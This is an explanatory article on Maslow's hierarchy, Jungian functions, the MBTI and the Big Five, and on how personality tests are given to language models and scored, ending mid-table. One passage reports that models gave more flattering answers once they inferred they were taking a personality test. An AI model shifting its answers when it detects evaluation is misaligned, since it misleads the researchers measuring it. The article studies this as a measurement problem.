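# Maslow's needs, Jung's functions and personality tests in language models

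## Maslow's needs, Jung's functions and what a personality test is

Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) are probably the two ideas from psychology that most people could name without having studied it. Maslow, an American psychologist, proposed in 1943 that people pursue five kinds of need in a rough order, from food up to "self-actualization". The MBTI is a questionnaire that sorts people into sixteen types, each with a four-letter code. Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers based it on the theory of the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung. In the last few years, people have begun to apply both to language models. These are the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn to predict the next piece of text.

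Calling a model "an INTJ" means that someone gave it a Myers–Briggs questionnaire and its answers were scored as introversion, intuition, thinking and judging. The claim that a model "seeks self-actualization" uses Maslow's name for the highest need and is usually based on something the model wrote about itself.

The INTJ claim holds only if the questionnaire gives the same letters when repeated a week later and those letters represent something more than the answers that produced them. The sixteen types must also exist among people, because the claim assigns the model to a human type. The self-actualization claim requires more than a score. Something in the model would have to function as a need, so that lacking it changes what the model pursues and getting it reverses that change.

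### What a test score is worth

An agency that matches flatmates might want to know which applicants are tidy. It could give them thirty statements, called items, such as "I wash up straight after eating", and ask them to rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The agency would then add up the answers, reversing the scale for items like "I can live with a dirty stove". The score is based on self-report because the applicants describe themselves, whereas a photograph of the kitchen would be a record of behaviour.

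Reliability is how far a test gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. An agency can use a test that scores an applicant 120 in March and 118 in April, but not one that drops the score to 65 when the applicant's life hasn't changed. A related measure, internal consistency, is how well a person's answers to different items fit together within a single sitting.

Construct validity is how well a test's score reflects the trait it claims to measure, and a reliable test can have none. An applicant who badly wants the room can work out which answers the agency likes and give them every month, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Another applicant agrees with almost any statement regardless of its content, which is called acquiescence. Both get repeatable scores that have little to do with tidiness. The agency can discover this only by comparing the scores with evidence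 from outside the questionnaire, such as reports from former flatmates.

Suppose the agency has answers from a thousand applicants. Factor analysis is a statistical method that finds which items rise and fall together, and so how many traits they reflect. If people who agree about washing up also agree about making beds and clearing desks, one trait could account for all of it. If the items about planning the week form a separate cluster, the agency has been measuring two traits under one name. The method relies on differences between respondents, so it needs many respondents. A person then reads the items in each cluster and chooses a name for the trait, such as tidiness.

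### Maslow's five needs

In *A Theory of Human Motivation*, Maslow (1943) put physiological needs such as hunger, thirst and sleep first. Safety comes second. For a small child, safety means a predictable world, and in a settled adult the need for it shows mostly as a preference for secure jobs and savings accounts. Love, which includes having a place in a group, is third, and esteem, which covers both self-respect and the respect of others, is fourth. Self-actualization, the desire to make full use of one's abilities, comes last.

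The order rests on what Maslow called prepotency, meaning that a less basic need gains force only once the more basic ones are largely met. Someone who lacks food, safety, love and esteem will mostly want food. In the extreme case, they remember, notice and plan for little but food, and imagine paradise as a place with enough to eat. Maslow wrote that "a want that is satisfied is no longer a want", so hunger stops driving their behaviour once they are reliably fed.

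Maslow's hierarchy implies that when people can no longer meet a lower need, it should gain priority over every need above it, and that once they meet it, it should weaken and the next need up should grow stronger. Both predictions are about change, so a proper test has to follow the same people as their circumstances shift.

Maslow qualified his theory much more than textbooks do. As an illustration, he guessed that the average citizen has satisfied 85 per cent of his physiological needs, 70 per cent of his needs for safety, 50 for love, 40 for esteem and 10 for self-actualization, so all five are partly active at once. He listed people who don't fit the order: those who put esteem before love, artists who create despite hunger, long-term unemployed people who stop wanting anything beyond food, and martyrs who give up everything for an ideal. He added that the theory covers what people want,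 which may differ from what they do, and that the needs are more often unconscious than conscious. These qualifications are sensible psychology, but they make the theory hard to test because it can accommodate many observations that seem to refute it.

Maslow also separated behaviour that aims at something from behaviour that merely expresses what a person is like, such as a bass voice or a springy walk. Style is often expressive, so on his account how a person talks is weak evidence about what that person needs.

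*Eupsychian Theory I* (Sosteric, 2026) traces the familiar pyramid not to Maslow but to Charles McDermid, who published it in a business magazine in 1960. Sosteric objects that it omits half of Maslow's 1943 theory, the needs to know and to understand. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, however, Maslow kept cognition outside the hierarchy because he saw it as a tool that serves every level. The 1943 paper partly supports both views. In it, Maslow calls the cognitive capacities tools, but he finds that account incomplete and "rather tentatively" postulates a basic desire to know with a small hierarchy of its own. The top of the pyramid is also unsettled, because Maslow placed self-transcendence above self-actualization in his last years, according to Scientific American's *Who Created Maslow's Iconic Pyramid?*

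### How the hierarchy has fared

Starvation research gives the bottom of the hierarchy its best support. In the Minnesota experiment of 1944–45, Ancel Keys and colleagues fed 36 healthy men about half their usual food for 24 weeks. The men talked and dreamed about food, read cookbooks, and lost interest in sex and company, much like Maslow's hungry man. But they were also conscientious objectors who kept starving for an ideal, so they fit the exception Maslow made for people who put their ideals ahead of their basic needs.

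The evidence is weaker for the higher needs. In *Maslow Reconsidered*, Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell (1976) reviewed the research then available, much of it on people at work, including ten factor-analytic studies and three in which people ranked their needs. The items did not consistently fall into Maslow's five groups, though there were some signs of a cruder division into lower and higher needs. The claim that deprivation makes a need dominant found no strong support except for self-actualization, which is at the top of the hierarchy, while Maslow's theory starts from hunger at the bottom. Studies that followed people over time did not show that satisfying one need activates the next. For example, Douglas Hall and Khalil Nougaim (1968) followed 49 young managers for five years and thought that career stages explained the changes in their concerns better than a hierarchy did.

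A defender of Maslow can fairly reply that employed managers are the wrong people to ask, because none of them is starving or in danger and so their lower needs barely vary. Louis Tay and Ed Diener (2011), in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, used a far wider sample of 60,865 people in 123 countries, polled by Gallup between 2005 and 2010. They examined how well-being related to having food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. Across the world, people whose needs were met had higher well-being, and people did tend to secure food and safety before the rest. But the order in which needs were met made little difference to how much people benefited, and those short of food or safety could still gain from friends and respect.

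Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the findings made Maslow's theory "largely correct", apart from that departure. This seems generous, because the survey supports the list of needs and, to some extent, the order in which people meet them, but not prepotency. Testing prepotency would require tracking whether people's wants change as each need is met, which the survey did not do. The data that The Psychologist cites in Maslow's favour don't test the order of needs either. They link values he thought self-actualizing, such as spontaneity, with creativity and lower anxiety, so they are relevant only to his picture of a flourishing person. In *Who Built Maslow's Pyramid?*, a history of the symbol, Bridgman, Cummings and Ballard (2019) say that the hierarchy has little empirical support.

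### Jung's two attitudes and four functions

Maslow's theory concerns what people want, while Jung's concerns how they perceive the world and reach judgements about it. In *Psychological Types*, Jung (1921) began by distinguishing two attitudes, extraversion and introversion. An extravert's decisions follow outer facts, so he wears a coat because it is cold and admires the new tenor because everyone does. An introvert's decisions depend more on his own view of the facts. Jung believed that the difference was largely inborn, since two children of the same mother can show opposite attitudes very early, and that it was distributed at random across social classes and both sexes. He based his argument on clinical experience. He also held that the unconscious compensates for the conscious attitude, so that an extreme extravert has a self-centred, childish introversion that remains unconscious.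 A questionnaire about conscious preferences would therefore measure only half of a type in Jung's sense.

Jung added four functions to the attitudes. Thinking and feeling are ways of judging, by logic and by value, and he called them rational. Sensation and intuition are ways of perceiving, through the senses and through a grasp of possibilities. He called these irrational, meaning only that they don't involve judgement. Each function can take either attitude, which gives eight combinations that later writers abbreviate to two letters. Extraverted intuition (Ne) ranges over possibilities in the outside world, while introverted intuition (Ni) works towards a single inner picture. Extraverted sensation (Se) attends to what is present, and introverted sensation (Si) compares it with stored impressions. Extraverted thinking (Te) organizes things by outward standards of what works. *Four Page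 Handout on Psychological Types* (Beebe, 2024) describes introverted thinking (Ti) as naming, defining and understanding; extraverted feeling (Fe) as validating, affirming and relating; and introverted feeling (Fi) as appraising and establishing value.

John Beebe, a Jungian analyst in San Francisco, also devised the best-known model of how the eight functions fit together in one person. In *Evolving the eight-function model*, Beebe writes that Jung thought most people develop one rational and one irrational function and leave the rest largely unconscious. Beebe gave all eight a position and a character. The leading function acts as a hero, the second as a parent, the third as an eternal child, and the fourth as the anima or animus, Jung's terms for an inner figure of the other sex. The same four functions with their attitudes reversed make up the shadow, where they appear as an opposing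 personality, a harsh elder, a trickster and a demon.

He found these characters in his own dreams. In one, President Lyndon Johnson represented his heroic and rather high-handed extraverted intuition. He then looked for the pattern in patients, acquaintances and films, and concluded that it was universal. This is a respectable enough way to generate hypotheses, but it hardly tests them, because he already knew what he expected to find.

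### From functions to sixteen types

Briggs and Myers needed something that a questionnaire could score. They kept extraversion against introversion (E or I), sensing against intuition (S or N) and thinking against feeling (T or F), and added judging against perceiving (J or P). The last letter shows whether a person turns a judging or a perceiving function towards the outside world. A rule then derives the functions from the letters. In an INTJ, J means that the judging function, thinking, is extraverted (Te). Because the person is an introvert, the extraverted function comes second, and introverted intuition (Ni) leads. The rule assumes that one of the first two functions is extraverted and the other introverted. Beebe notes that Myers drew this assumption from a single sentence in a long and often contradictory book.

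The table shows the rule applied to three types. The ENFJ column is Beebe's own example, and the other two apply his scheme to two types that differ by one letter.

| Position in Beebe's model | ENFJ | INTJ | INTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero or heroine | Fe | Ni | Ti |
| Father or mother | Ni | Te | Ne |
| Eternal child | Se | Fi | Si |
| Anima or animus | Ti | Se | Fe |
| Opposing personality | Fi | Ne | Te |
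| Harsh elder (senex or witch) | Ne | Ti | Ni |
| Trickster | Si | Fe | Se |
| Demonic personality | Te | Si | Fi |

INTJ and INTP differ by only one letter, but they share none of their first four functions. Under this rule, a respondent near the middle of the J–P scale could change one answer and swap every conscious function for a shadow one.

Types and functions are separate claims, and evidence for one does not support the other. The type claim is that people fall into one of two classes on each letter. The function claim is that there are eight distinguishable ways of perceiving and judging, which could be true even if everybody used all eight in varying amounts. The MBTI scores the letters and infers the functions. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, a study of language models, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) score each function separately and assign no type,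 so a respondent can score high on both Ti and Te. In *The Case Against Type Dynamics*, James Reynierse (2009) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the claim that the inferred order of functions matters in people had no empirical support.

### Do people come in sixteen types?

In *Measuring the MBTI... And Coming Up Short* (1993), David Pittenger pointed out that scores on each scale mostly form one hump, with many people near the middle, where the cut-off falls. If the letters marked real classes, the scores should form two humps with a dip between them. Two people who share a letter can be much further apart than two with almost identical scores who fall on either side of the cut-off and get different letters. Pittenger also reported that up to half of those who retake the test after as little as five weeks get a different type.

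The two findings are connected. Suppose that 85 per cent of people keep any given letter on retest, which is quite good, and that the letters change independently. Only about 52 per cent (0.85 to the fourth power) would then keep all four letters, so nearly half would still get a new type.

Robert McCrae and Paul Costa (1989) gave 468 adults the MBTI and a questionnaire for the Big Five, a rival description of personality. They found four fairly independent MBTI scales, each matching one of the Big Five, and no sign of distinct types. E–I correlated with extraversion and S–N with openness, both at about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. T–F and J–P correlated with agreeableness and conscientiousness, respectively, at between 0.4 and 0.5. The fifth trait, neuroticism, had no counterpart in the MBTI.

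Defenders of the MBTI can cite Robert and Mary Margaret Capraro (2002), who pooled the reliability figures they could find and judged them generally strong, although very few of the studies that used the test had reported any. They can also point out that the publisher describes the result as a starting point, to be settled in conversation by the person it describes, and warns against using it in hiring. McCrae and Costa's own correlations also show that the scales measure something. These are good defences of four continuous scales, but they don't justify dividing those scales into sixteen types, and a claim like "this model is an INTJ" relies on the types.

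### The Big Five

The five traits are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists derived them more from dictionaries than from a theory of the mind. They collected the words people use to describe one another, had large numbers of people rate themselves and others, and ran factor analyses, which repeatedly produced about five clusters. The scheme gives each person a score on each trait rather than a type, and it doesn't explain why someone has a trait such as conscientiousness.

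The Big Five model has held up much better than the MBTI's types. McCrae, Antonio Terracciano and colleagues (2005) collected ratings of 11,985 people by others who knew them, in 50 cultures, and recovered the five clusters in most of the cultures. Michael Gurven and colleagues (2013) could not recover them among 632 Tsimane adults, forager-farmers in Bolivia, so the structure may depend on the population tested. The traits also modestly predict outcomes outside the questionnaire. Murray Barrick and Michael Mount (1991) pooled 117 studies and put the correlation between conscientiousness and job performance at about 0.2, which is useful for screening thousands of applicants but not much help in judging a single applicant.

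### How a language model comes to answer an item

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. Given all the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. When a researcher enters a test item and asks for a number from 1 to 5, the reply "4" appears because the network gave "4" a high probability at that spot. Many recent models generate working text first, and the number then depends on that text too. This procedure can produce an answer without the network using a record of its own traits, but the probabilities could still reflect some stable tendency, and it takes evidence to determine whether they do.

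A network that has only learned to predict text will continue in whatever voice the text suggests. If the text is a shy accountant's diary, the network will answer questions as a shy accountant would. Developers turn this text predictor into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on sample conversations and reward the replies that human or automated raters prefer. This makes one voice the default, called the assistant character, which is usually helpful, polite and even-tempered. A persona prompt, which is an instruction to answer as a described person, can still replace it. So "this model" in "this model is an INTJ" might refer to the network, the assistant character or a role that the tester set up. A questionnaire can test the network only through the voice that answers it.

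## How a personality test is given to a language model and scored

A language model only produces probabilities for the next token, so a tester has to decide what counts as its answer to a questionnaire item. The tester can read the probabilities directly, require a reply in a fixed format such as a number from 1 to 5, or let the model write freely and score the text afterwards. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, supports all three methods. Each method can produce a score even when the model gave no usable answer.

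### Comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B"

In *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?*, Pan and Zeng (2023) used a 93-question Myers–Briggs test in which every question has two options, A and B. Their algorithm enters a question into the model, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The algorithm compares only the probabilities of "A" and "B" and takes the higher as the answer. If "A" has a probability of 3 per cent and "B" has 2 per cent, the answer is A, even though the model would nearly always have written something else. Each answer counts towards one letter, and the letter with more answers in each pair goes into the personality type. ChatGPT, for example, had 12 answers for extraversion and 9 for introversion, so E went into its type.

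This method assumes that the model makes its choice in the first token of its reply. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that ranking the options by probability made sense for models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their written continuations were often impossible to interpret. Post-trained models, however, often begin with "Sure" or "My answer is", or decline to answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six such models 414 opinion-poll questions and compared the most probable first letter with the choice in the written reply. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two disagreed on as many as 66 per cent of the questions, partly because the model refused to answer up to half of them. For the largest Llama 2 model, they disagreed on 13 per cent.

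Those models are old, and the mismatch shrinks as models get better at following instructions. But reasoning models write working text first, so the tester must look for the answer after that text. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, did this in comparing eight ways of getting closed answers from ten open models, using 32 million simulated survey responses. The probability methods still produced more invalid answers than the others, especially with reasoning models. The study measured how well models predict real people's political answers, so it can't show which method best captures a model's own traits, but invalid answers are a problem for either purpose.

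Refusals also complicate the scoring. Pan and Zeng left out the questions that GPT-4 refused with replies such as "I have no personality". Comparing "A" with "B" always produces a letter, so they presumably took GPT-4's answers from its written replies. GPT-4's counts add up to 80 rather than 93, and the missing answers are spread unevenly across the scales. The other models each have 21 answers on extraversion and introversion, while GPT-4 has only 15, ten of them for introversion. If all six missing answers had gone to extraversion, GPT-4 would have been an E by 11 to 10. That is unlikely, but someone who sees only the four letters can't tell that the first one depends on unanswered questions.

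Ties are another weak point. When Pan and Zeng put sample answers before the questions they gave Bloom, an open model, its count for sensing and intuition changed from 14–12 to 13–13, and its count for judging and perceiving changed from 12–10 to 11–11. They still gave Bloom a letter for each pair, and both letters changed, although only one answer in each pair had changed.

The two-option format prevents a respondent from agreeing with everything. It also protects against flattering answers, but only if both options are equally attractive. One of Pan and Zeng's sample questions offers a choice between acting or speaking "very quickly without thinking" and acting according to reason, and the second is clearly more attractive. Some models tend to choose the letter A whatever it stands for, so a careful tester asks each question again with the options swapped.

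### Asking for a number from 1 to 5

Most personality questionnaires instead use a Likert scale, on which the respondent rates how much they agree with a statement. In a typical prompt, Zai and colleagues listed 33 statements and told the model to reply only with numbers from 1 to 5, on one numbered line per statement. A program then reads off the scores. This method assumes that the model uses the scale in the same way throughout and that the statements can apply to a model. One statement is about sensing the emotional atmosphere of a room and adjusting to it, and it isn't obvious what a 5 would mean for a chatbot, which is never in a room.

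Long questionnaires can also come back incomplete. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), a 120-item Big Five test was sent as a single request, and a DeepSeek model returned only about 50 answers, while ChatGPT never returned more than 101. The study therefore split the test into six groups of 20 items. Zai and colleagues abandoned a test condition if fewer than 80 per cent of its runs gave a readable answer sheet. This rule catches a model that stops filling in the form, but not one that fills it in without regard to what the items say. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 models on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, and five of them returned readable answer sheets with the same number for every item.

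Meyer and colleagues put each item in a new conversation, which avoids two effects of showing many items together. When a model answers a whole list, its earlier answers become part of its input, so it can keep later answers consistent with them. A long list also makes it obvious that the text is a personality test. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models gave more flattering answers once they had seen enough items to infer that they were taking a personality test. Separate conversations are therefore a stricter test of consistency, but they are less like the human test, since people see the whole questionnaire and can remember their answers.

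A tester can prevent unreadable replies by blocking every token except the permitted answers, as Meyer and colleagues did with the open models. Restricting replies in this way worked best overall in the comparison by Ahnert and colleagues, but it also records an answer where a model would otherwise have refused. Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, asked three models pairs of questions that differed only in positive or negative wording, on subjects such as health and finance. Llama 3.3 70B gave a disclaimer such as "I am an AI model" instead of an answer in about 38 per cent of cases, against about 7 per cent for DeepSeek V3. Restricting the replies would have made the two models look equally willing to express a view.

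### Stories scored by another model

In the Thematic Apperception Test, which Henry Murray and Christiana Morgan introduced in the 1930s, the respondent looks at ambiguous pictures of people and tells a story about each one instead of giving ratings. Psychologists call this a projective test because it is based on the assumption that storytellers project their own wishes, fears and conflicts onto the characters. It might seem well suited to finding a model's needs, since the model never has to describe itself.

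Kundu and Goswami showed 30 of the pictures to GPT-4o and QvQ 72B and asked what had led up to the scene, what the characters were thinking and feeling, and how it ended. They rated the stories on eight dimensions, including the complexity of the characters, self-esteem and the handling of aggression. Llama 3.1 405B marked signs of anxiety and motivational drives, and OpenAI's o1 then wrote a "psychological report". The printed rubric runs from 1 to 5, but the paper reports scores of 6, so it is hard to know what any of the scores mean. The psychological report is even weaker evidence, because a model asked for one will write it even if the stories contain nothing to diagnose.

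Dzega and colleagues had each of 15 models write 63 stories, each in a new conversation, with three stories for every combination of seven pictures and three wordings of the instructions. To choose which models would score the stories, they compared candidates' ratings with those of human experts on 90 stories from the scoring guidelines. The four they kept ranked the stories much as the experts did, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.68. They excluded two other stories because some candidates declined to rate them.

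Even with good scorers, it is unclear what the scores measure. The models did worst on aggression, self-esteem and moral investment, and Dzega and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether the models avoided hostile material or were unable to portray it well. Larger and newer models mostly scored higher, from 5.1 out of 7 for Llama 3.2 to 6.7 for GPT-5. This looks more like storytelling skill than personality, particularly as two of the dimensions are related to intelligence-test scores in people. All four scorers were also among the 15 storytellers, so GPT-5 helped grade its own work. But self-preference can't explain the whole ranking, because two other scorers, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got only middling marks.

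Projection assumes a storyteller with wishes and fears, but the test would need to establish that a model has them. If a model tells a grim story about a figure huddled beside a gun, it may simply be telling the kind of story that people tell about such a picture.

Open answers can also be about the respondent. *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave nine models a Big Five questionnaire and short real-life scenarios to answer in their own words. Two of the nine, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, also rated the responses and agreed closely (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On extraversion, Mixtral 8x7B scored 2 out of 5 on the questionnaire and 5 in the scenarios. A psychologist who got those results from one person would doubt that both tests measured the same trait.

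### Who counts as the respondent

In a human study, each person is one respondent. A tester can treat a language model as a single respondent, sample it many times, or have it play many people, and these choices support different conclusions.

Meyer and colleagues counted each of their 56 models as one respondent, so they could compare models with one another. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) instead sampled each model repeatedly, using three sets of background instructions, three temperatures (settings for how often the software picks a less likely token) and three runs of each combination, which gave 27 answers per item. Such repeats show how much a model's answers vary, but they are like one person taking the test 27 times rather than a sample of 27 people. A researcher who ran a factor analysis on them would be looking for traits in what may be random variation.

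Persona prompts produce respondents who differ much more. Ahnert and colleagues described real survey participants to their models and had the models predict each person's answers. Zai and colleagues had models role-play more than 2,100 fictional characters, including Aladdin and King Claudius, and gave each one the questionnaire. The scores show how a model portrays Aladdin, which is useful for simulating people or controlling characters. They are weak evidence of what the assistant character is like when nobody has assigned it a role. To measure that, Zai and colleagues also tested the models without a role.

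Li and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether a model is an agent that can report on itself, as a self-report questionnaire assumes. A model's replies reflect the many characters in its training data. Repeated testing can't settle the question, since a fictional character can also give the same answers every time.

### From answers to a score

Once the tester has a set of numbers, a scoring rule combines them. Zai and colleagues took theirs from an open-source questionnaire for people and used it to measure whether activation steering had changed a model's scores. Each of Jung's eight functions has positively keyed items, where agreement raises the score, and negatively keyed items, where it lowers the score. If P is the average answer to the positive items and N the average answer to the negative ones, then

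w = 0.7P + 0.3(6 − N)

score = 100(w − 1)/4

Subtracting N from 6 reverses the negative items, so that a 1 becomes a 5. The second line converts w, which runs from 1 to 5, into a score from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores that some simple ways of answering would produce on every function.

| Way of answering | P | N | w | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to everything | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 30 |
| 3 to everything | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 50 |
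| 5 to everything | 5 | 5 | 3.8 | 70 |
| Mildly favourable | 4 | 2 | 4.0 | 75 |
| Entirely favourable | 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 100 |

A respondent who answers 5 to everything contradicts itself, yet scores 20 points more than one who answers 3 throughout, because the positive items carry more weight. Suppose a respondent's true level on a function is t, from 1 to 5, and acquiescence raises every answer by b. Then P = t + b and N = 6 − t + b. Putting these into the rule gives w = t + 0.4b, so each point of acquiescence adds 10 points to the score. If both weights were 0.5, b would cancel out.

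Acquiescence can also be negative. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". Two models with the same t could therefore get quite different scores under Zai and colleagues' rule.

Meyer and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate response bias (b) as (P + N)/2 − 3 and t as (P − N)/2 + 3. On their Big Five questionnaire, response bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people.

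This arithmetic is easy to get wrong. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as substitutes for survey respondents, corrects an earlier version that had reversed the negatively keyed items for people but not for models. The mistake roughly doubled the apparent gap between models and people on those items, and correcting it changed which model ranked best. The earlier version had also measured acquiescence by the difference between the two averages, which rises when a respondent pays attention to the items' content.

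Flattering self-description is harder to remove, because a respondent who gives flattering answers still responds to the content of the items. For the flattering respondent in the last row of the table, Meyer and colleagues' formulas give t = 5 and b = 0, the same result as for a sincere respondent with the highest possible level of the function. Negatively keyed items can't be used to distinguish the two if they are all unflattering, as the published samples are. A positive item for extraverted feeling is "You feel responsible for ensuring everyone in a group feels included", while a negative one describes paranoid thoughts about other people's motives. Someone who cares little for group harmony but isn't paranoid would deny the second statement and gain points for a function they hardly use.

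With no role or steering, the three models that Zai and colleagues tested scored between 64 and 90 on all eight functions. Of those 24 scores, 21 were above 70, the most that indiscriminate agreement can produce, so the models must have been responding to the items' content. But mildly favourable answers would also produce scores well within this range, at 75 on every function. Jung thought that most people leave most of their functions undeveloped, so high scores on all eight look more like a flattering self-description than a psychological type. Comparing each function with the model's own average would remove any flattery that raised all eight scores equally, but not the effect of some functions having more flattering items than others.

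## Myers–Briggs types reported for language models

Most of the types people have reported for chatbots fall into two groups. Testers who use the Open Extended Jungian Type Scales (OEJTS), a free alternative to the MBTI, tend to get INTJ, while those who use the questions on the website 16Personalities tend to get ENFJ. The two types share intuition and judging but differ in the other two letters.

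### Models from 2023 and 2024

Two groups typed ChatGPT in 2023 and differed by one letter. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported ENFJ for ChatGPT and ISTJ for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, in *ChatGPT an ENFJ, Bard an ISTJ*. Pan and Zeng typed ChatGPT as ENTJ. They also typed GPT-4 as INTJ, Bloom as ISTJ, two sizes of BaiChuan as ENFP and INFP, and OpenLlama as INFJ. They concluded that models have different personality types, but they reported no repeat runs. Eight of the 24 letters they assigned across the six models rested on a lead of two answers or fewer, so one changed answer could have flipped the letter or left a tie.

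Further training changed Bloom's type as easily as sample answers had. The type went from ISTJ to INTP after training on Chinese Wikipedia, to INFP after training on questions and answers, and to ISTP after training on examination problems, although the number of answers for each letter changed by no more than two.

In *Machine Mindset*, Cui, Lv and colleagues (2023) trained models to have a chosen type. They had ChatGPT write pairs of replies to ordinary instructions, such as a thinking reply and a feeling reply, and trained each model on the four sets of replies that matched the letters of its type. They then trained it on questions about its own personality, with answers that fitted that type. When the models later took a Myers–Briggs questionnaire, they were repeating something close to those answers. Cui and colleagues treat the questionnaire as a reference point rather than proof. They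 added the second stage because they expected a model trained only to behave like a type might describe itself inaccurately, which is a good reason to be careful with self-report from any model.

Heston and Gillette (2025), in *Large Language Models Demonstrate Distinct Personality Profiles*, gave the OEJTS to four chatbots available in April 2024, 15 times each, in a new chat each time. They left out GPT-4 because it kept replying that it had no emotions or personality. Claude 3 Opus was typed as INTJ in all 15 runs. The most common type for ChatGPT-3.5 was ENTJ, which it got in only seven runs.

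ENTJ was the more frequent of two quite different results, and most of the other eight runs were ISTJ. ChatGPT-3.5 was extraverted in eight runs and intuitive in eight, and the seven ENTJ runs account for all but one of each. At least six of its seven introverted runs must therefore have been sensing. Since it was judging in every run and thinking in all but one, at least five of those six were ISTJ.

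Heston and Gillette's figures for Gemini Advanced can't all be right. The paper reports INFJ in nine of 15 runs but sensing in 60 per cent, which leaves at most six runs that could have been scored as intuitive, the N in INFJ.

Heston and Gillette also gave the same chatbots a Big Five test, and the extraversion scores fit poorly with the types. Claude 3 Opus, typed as an introvert in every OEJTS run, had the highest average extraversion of the four, at 73.5. ChatGPT-3.5, the only one that leaned towards extraversion on the OEJTS, averaged 51.2. In people, the two kinds of test largely agree about extraversion, so one would expect something closer to the reverse. The researchers acknowledge that the two tests disagree and suggest that tests made for people may not suit models.

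### Open models and quantization

*A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* (Tshimula, Galekwa and Chikhaoui, 2026) reviews a 2025 study in which Lucio La Cava and Andrea Tagarelli gave Myers–Briggs and Big Five tests to 12 agents built on open models. They reported that each agent had a distinct personality and that most kept their own type when told to adopt another. "Distinct" may be too strong, since later work cites the study as finding that ENFJ was the dominant type.

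That later work is *When Personality Meets Quantization* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Quantization means storing the numbers that make up a network at lower precision, so that it needs less memory. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that normally needs four graphics cards can run on one if each number is stored in 4 bits instead of 16. Many people use quantized models, so it matters whether quantization changes the personality a model appears to have.

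Fu and colleagues tested six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each at full precision, in two 4-bit versions and in a 2-bit version. They presented one statement at a time, and the model had to answer with a letter from A (agree) to G (disagree). The software always took the most probable letter, so a single pass was enough and any difference between versions came from the compression, not chance.

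Of the 24 results, 19 were ENFJ and five were ENTJ. Compression changed the type in five of the 18 compressed versions, always by switching between thinking (T) and feeling (F). The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, was ENTJ at full precision and ENFJ in all three compressed versions. This is good evidence that compression does not change the other three letters on this test. It is weaker evidence about personality, because a letter can stay the same even when the model's answers change.

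The questionnaire's 60 statements come from 16Personalities, although Fu and colleagues call it a standardized MBTI. Eleven measure confidence and worry, on a fifth scale that the MBTI doesn't have. The other 49 determine the four-letter type, and many have an answer that suits a polite assistant. For example, agreeing that you easily empathize with people unlike you counts towards feeling, and so does denying that you enjoy watching people argue. Fu and colleagues suspect that ENFJ reflects the assistant character produced by post-training, which seems right to me, judging only by the items.

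Fu and colleagues also told each model to answer as each of the sixteen types. At full precision, the small Llama model matched the assigned type in 7 of 16 cases. The largest models answered as ENFJ whatever type the prompt described, but followed the prompt more often once compressed. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign of a robust built-in personality. But Pan and Zeng found that ChatGPT readily changed from ENTJ to INFP when given a role, while weaker models barely changed. Large models can easily play a described character, and compression shouldn't make this easier, so it would be worth ruling out a problem with the prompts or scoring before accepting that interpretation.

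Fu and colleagues also examined the networks' layers, which process text in sequence. In the small Llama model, the probabilities of the seven options stayed close together until about layer 21 of 32, and then one option became more probable than the rest. They compare this to a person gradually forming a view of themselves, but the same could happen with any multiple-choice question, and they report no comparison with questions on other subjects.

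In a further experiment, the researchers mixed an earlier layer's preferences into the final answer, and the small Llama model's type changed several times. Even the mildest setting gave the earlier layer five times the weight of the last layer. The changes therefore show the effect of taking answers from an unfinished computation, and provide little evidence of how stable the type is in normal use.

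### Models released in 2026

Type results for newer models come from hobby projects rather than journals. Zonted's blog post *every ai is intj* reports 100 OEJTS runs for each of six models. The result was INTJ in 597 of the 600 runs, including 99 for Claude Opus 4.7 and all 100 each for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models wrote the reports that these figures come from, and a model can write such a report without completing every run. The figures are still consistent with the result for Claude 3 Opus two years earlier.

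The website AI Psychometrics, whose sample includes GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, obtained mostly INTJ from the OEJTS and mostly ENFJ from Big Five scores, which were available for fewer models. The ENFJ result reflects the models' average Big Five scores, which were 81.6 out of 120 for extraversion, 86.9 for openness, 104.3 for agreeableness and 107.7 for conscientiousness. If each trait has 24 items scored from 1 to 5, the midpoint is 72 and all four scores lie above it. Matching the traits to letters as McCrae and Costa did for people then gives E, N, F and J.

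| Model | Test | Reported type | Consistency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023) | 93 two-option questions | ENTJ | No repeat runs reported | Pan and Zeng |
| GPT-4 | 93 two-option questions | INTJ | No repeat runs reported; refused questions left out | Pan and Zeng |
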